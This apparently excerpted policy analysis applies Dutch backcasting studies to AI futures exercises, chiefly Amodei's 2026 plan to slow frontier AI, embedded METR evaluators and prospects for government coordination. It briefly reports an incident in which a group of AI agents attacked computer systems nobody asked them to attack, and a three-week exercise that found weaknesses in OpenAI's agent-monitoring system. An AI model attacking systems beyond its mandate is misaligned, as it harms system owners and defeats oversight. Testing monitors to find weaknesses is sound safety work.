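Researchers have also brought people together to describe a desirable future for AI. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) reports on a workshop about the semiconductor industry, which makes the chips that AI systems run on. People from industry, universities and policy met in a European country in early 2025 for five hours on each of two days. The organisers asked them about the challenges and risks they saw and the solutions they proposed. They also asked what an ideal future for the industry would look like and what measures would be needed to reach it.

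These questions largely overlap with the first four of Quist's five steps. Like the household study, the workshop was short and had a mainly academic aim, which was to explore what experts thought. That makes follow-up less likely. However, a chip company does not need a research grant to change how it makes or buys something.

A second workshop dealt with openness in AI, including who may inspect, use and change AI systems. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), participants listened to presentations and panel discussions on the first day and worked together in three sessions on the second. They began by imagining desirable futures ten years ahead, the values behind these futures and the role of AI in them. The organisers did not seek consensus because they thought doing so would suppress conflicting interests and minority views.

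Van de Kerkhof drew a similar lesson from the COOL climate dialogue. The advice is useful for understanding a disagreement, but the household study, with its three visions, suggests that it can make follow-up harder. Organisers of an open discussion could reduce this problem by asking at the end whether any participants want to pay for a next step together, even if the others disagree with it.

Work on AI policy shows why backward analysis is worth doing. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a US federal framework to regulate the most capable AI systems, which calls for evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and conditions for government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites" that reads like a list of obligations. Someone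 working backwards from a completed audit would have to ask who wrote the standard, who trained the auditors and who gave them access. Each answer would identify an earlier step and the person or organisation responsible for it.

The table shows the effects of the five exercises by level. The levels are minimums, since interviews and budgets like those Quist used could reveal effects that never became public.

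| Exercise | Starts from | Known effects | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | the present | the US vice-president read it; a commentator measures progress against it | attention |
| Worldbuilding contest | fixed features of a good 2045 | podcast series with creators of winning entries | attention |
| *A Narrow Path* | a chosen outcome | parliamentarians back similar rules in a campaign by the same group | political support |
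| Semiconductor workshop | present problems, then an ideal future | published paper | report |
| Openness workshop | desirable futures in ten years | published paper | report |

### A plan by someone who could carry out part of it

The next example had a much faster effect. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the improvement of their most capable models, known as the frontier, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models.

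Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

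Amodei's essay sets out a route in three steps, each of which depends on different people. The steps need not happen strictly in order. The essay is not a backcast, because it starts from present dangers instead of a detailed future.

| Step | Who has to act | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company | each company by itself | evaluators started at Anthropic; OpenAI pledged to do the same |
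| Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed | rival companies, with government support | Amodei published an outline for legislation |
| Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones | governments, including those of the US and China | the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

Anthropic committed to the first step in the essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI head Sam Altman then promised that his company would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

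On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

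METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined confidential information, but METR can publicly object to what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, for example, which works on biological risks, needs permission to publish its review of part of an Anthropic risk report. CNA also notes that experts are concerned that the companies choose their own evaluators. METR does not take payment for this work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

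There is less evidence that OpenAI has carried out its pledge. METR lists an exercise from October in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. This was useful, but three weeks of testing a single system is much less than permanent access to a company's work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but thinks the companies are not giving evaluators all the access they promised. He attributes this partly to their wish to protect intellectual property.

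By the time Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future AI. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long.

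### How much of this did the essay cause?

Outside review at Anthropic predates the essay. In May 2026, four months before the essay, METR (2026) published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also published before the essay, proposed a law requiring AI developers to engage at least one independent evaluator.

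The main changes in October were the depth of access and METR's right to publish without approval. The essay announced these changes but probably did not cause Anthropic to decide on them, since the chief executive made the commitment in the essay itself. Publication may still have made it harder for Anthropic to back out. Anthropic and the other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which gave Anthropic a second reason to go ahead.

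The essay probably had more influence on OpenAI, which made its pledge in direct response. But Altman said pacing had already been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. OpenAI might have admitted evaluators anyway, though perhaps later or without promising the same kind of access.

The essay did not lead to all of METR's later work at Anthropic. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast the company's AI development was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work had begun "well before" the essay's commitment and was separate from it. A future researcher who looked only at the dates could easily mistake the assessment for a result of that commitment.

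It is also uncertain whether the first essay had anything to do with the hotline with China. The hotline belongs to the third step, and Amodei (2026) welcomes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But the White House announced it in the same month as the first essay, in connection with a Chinese state visit, and governments usually prepare such visits well in advance.

### Is Anthropic actually slowing down?

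Embedded evaluators are meant to make promises about speed verifiable, but they do not slow anything down themselves. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR's researchers thought AI itself caused much of the increase. Their estimate is rough, and thezvi gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed.

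This does not show that the plan had failed, because METR's data ran from mid-August to late October, and Anthropic did not announce its training delay until 30 November. But a rough calculation suggests that the delay is small. A company working at twice its earlier speed makes two years' worth of progress in a year, and it would still make almost 1.8 years' worth if a six-week delay stopped all progress. Delaying one training run probably has a smaller effect, since researchers can continue with other work.

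Outsiders also have trouble checking such figures. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to speed up. His reason is plausible, and also convenient for a company with commercial secrets. Quist's readers could look up who had paid for Profetas and how much, but for some of the most important questions about AI companies, the public has to rely on METR's judgement of material that METR cannot publish.

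### Quist's factors applied to Amodei's plan

Quist considered eight propositions about what increases follow-up to be confirmed. They can serve as a checklist but not as a test. Amodei's plan is a useful example because it faced very different conditions inside Anthropic and outside it.

| Factor | Inside Anthropic | Among companies and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Participants contribute more than attendance | yes: access, office space and a training delay | partly: OpenAI gave outsiders access for three weeks |
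| Joint learning | yes, at least among some of its leaders | several heads of companies agree; the governments do not |
| The vision gives clear direction and tasks | yes, for evaluators | weak: no agreed limit on speed |
| There is a single vision | yes | no: some want to pace AI, others to win a race |
| The vision stays stable | yes, for eleven weeks | too early to judge |
| The vision is flexible | yes: three steps led to five principles for a law | too early to judge |
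| Institutional protection | yes, from the chief executive | mixed: the White House supports evaluators but not a slowdown |
| A vision champion emerges | yes, Amodei | Amodei, but he runs a competitor |

Inside Anthropic, the plan meets all eight conditions, though it barely meets some of them. Eleven weeks is a weak test of stability, since the visions Quist studied had lasted for years. The second essay's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. They keep the idea of slower progress with outside checks but put it in a form that a legislature could use.

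Several of the conditions also overlap here, because Amodei wrote the plan, promoted it, protected it and controlled the money and staff it needed. Unlike De Kuijer and Linsen in the Dutch studies, he could start without asking a funder. Anthropic's first step is therefore a good example of what happens when someone plans with his own resources. It provides little evidence on whether a vision or a workshop can persuade other people to use theirs, which is harder and is what backcasting tries to do.

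The second column looks more like the household study, in which people were interested but nobody took responsibility. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run competing AI companies, also expressed support for Amodei's proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese leader Xi Jinping dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook". In Quist's terms, the company heads may have learned something together, but the two governments whose help they need still define the problem as a race.

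Amodei is also an awkward advocate for a plan that covers his competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not think people should entrust Amodei with so much power, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Competitors may see limits that the leading company considers fair as a way of keeping them behind. The province of Gelderland could coordinate the Winterswijk projects more easily, partly because it was not competing with the farmers.

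### What could arrive within one or two years

The delays in the Dutch cases came from meetings, objections, contracts and funding applications. The table lists them alongside the British climate target and Amodei's essay.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Protein topic proposed, June 1992 | research project, June 1994 | 2 years |
| Protein topic proposed, June 1992 | Profetas, late 1999 | more than 7 years |
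| Protein study finished, April 1996 | first company project, 1997 | about 1 year |
| Province takes over in Winterswijk, December 1997 | regional programme, late 1999 | about 2 years |
| Royal Commission's advice, 2000 | Climate Change Act, 2008 | 8 years |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | evaluators inside Anthropic, October 2026 | 33 days |

Within one or two years, an exercise on AI could plausibly lead to a joint proposal, a pilot, a small research grant, or contacts between people who had not worked together before. Even the household study produced proposals in that time. A company can change its own practice sooner if someone with authority takes part in the exercise or reads the result.

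A large research programme or a new law would normally take longer. If an AI exercise finished at the end of 2026 and its successor programme took as long to follow as Profetas did, the programme would start in mid-2030. In response to METR's findings, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet an obstacle. If that extrapolation is even roughly right, research that starts in 2030 would come too late to influence how companies handle recursive self-improvement. If progress is slower, the research could still be very useful.

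Organisers can shorten the wait by choosing a next step for which money is already available, as it was for Profetas. They could time an AI exercise to end just before a funder chooses its priorities or a government begins to draft a law. They would then need to offer a finished proposal backed by a named organisation, since a funder cannot approve a general vision.

Choosing only steps that can happen quickly carries a risk. The ministry officials who dropped the protein study's long horizon ended up with symposiums and a day of vegetarian food. An AI exercise that counts only results within two years may likewise favour evaluations and voluntary pledges over the institutions that could make those pledges last.

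### Few decision-makers, but no shared owner

AI exercises may achieve more than the Dutch studies did, partly because so few people need convincing. Changing Dutch diets or landscapes required decisions from farmers, food manufacturers, supermarkets, officials and millions of consumers. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If so, a handful of directors could change how people build the most capable AI systems, and they have the money to do it.

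These people are also paying attention. Altman publicly answered Amodei soon after the essay appeared, whereas Jansen and his colleagues needed long discussions to get the Ministry of Agriculture to tolerate research on meat alternatives. Crises can help too. Swine fever led to new plans for Winterswijk, and Amodei gives the Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

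Competition might spread good practice. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's pledge fits this account, although Amodei has an obvious interest in the idea that Anthropic's success makes other companies safer. thezvi objects that Anthropic also encourages the others to build powerful AI faster, and doubts that the benefit outweighs this harm.

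One reason to expect less from AI pathway exercises is that acting alone is riskier for an AI company than for a farmer in Winterswijk. The farmer could restore a few fields without losing his farm if his neighbours did nothing, but an AI company that slows down may lose customers, staff and investors to one that does not. This risk matters more for limits on speed than for evaluators, who cost little compared with training a new model. That may explain why Anthropic gave METR access within weeks but adopted a much shorter waiting period than the one Amodei recommends for everyone.

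The companies can't solve this simply by agreeing to slow down together. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should work on voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws takes time. But companies can also abandon such standards quickly. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

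No one is therefore responsible for the plan's second and third steps in the way the province of Gelderland was for the Winterswijk programme. No company can set limits for its rivals, and the American government would have to want limits before it could negotiate them with China. An exercise could help by bringing together the officials who would have to draft such rules and the companies that would have to follow them, and asking each what they would need from the others. Such an exercise would be closer to the Winterswijk interviews and maps than to a scenario or an essay, and it would need a host that competing companies and governments all trusted.
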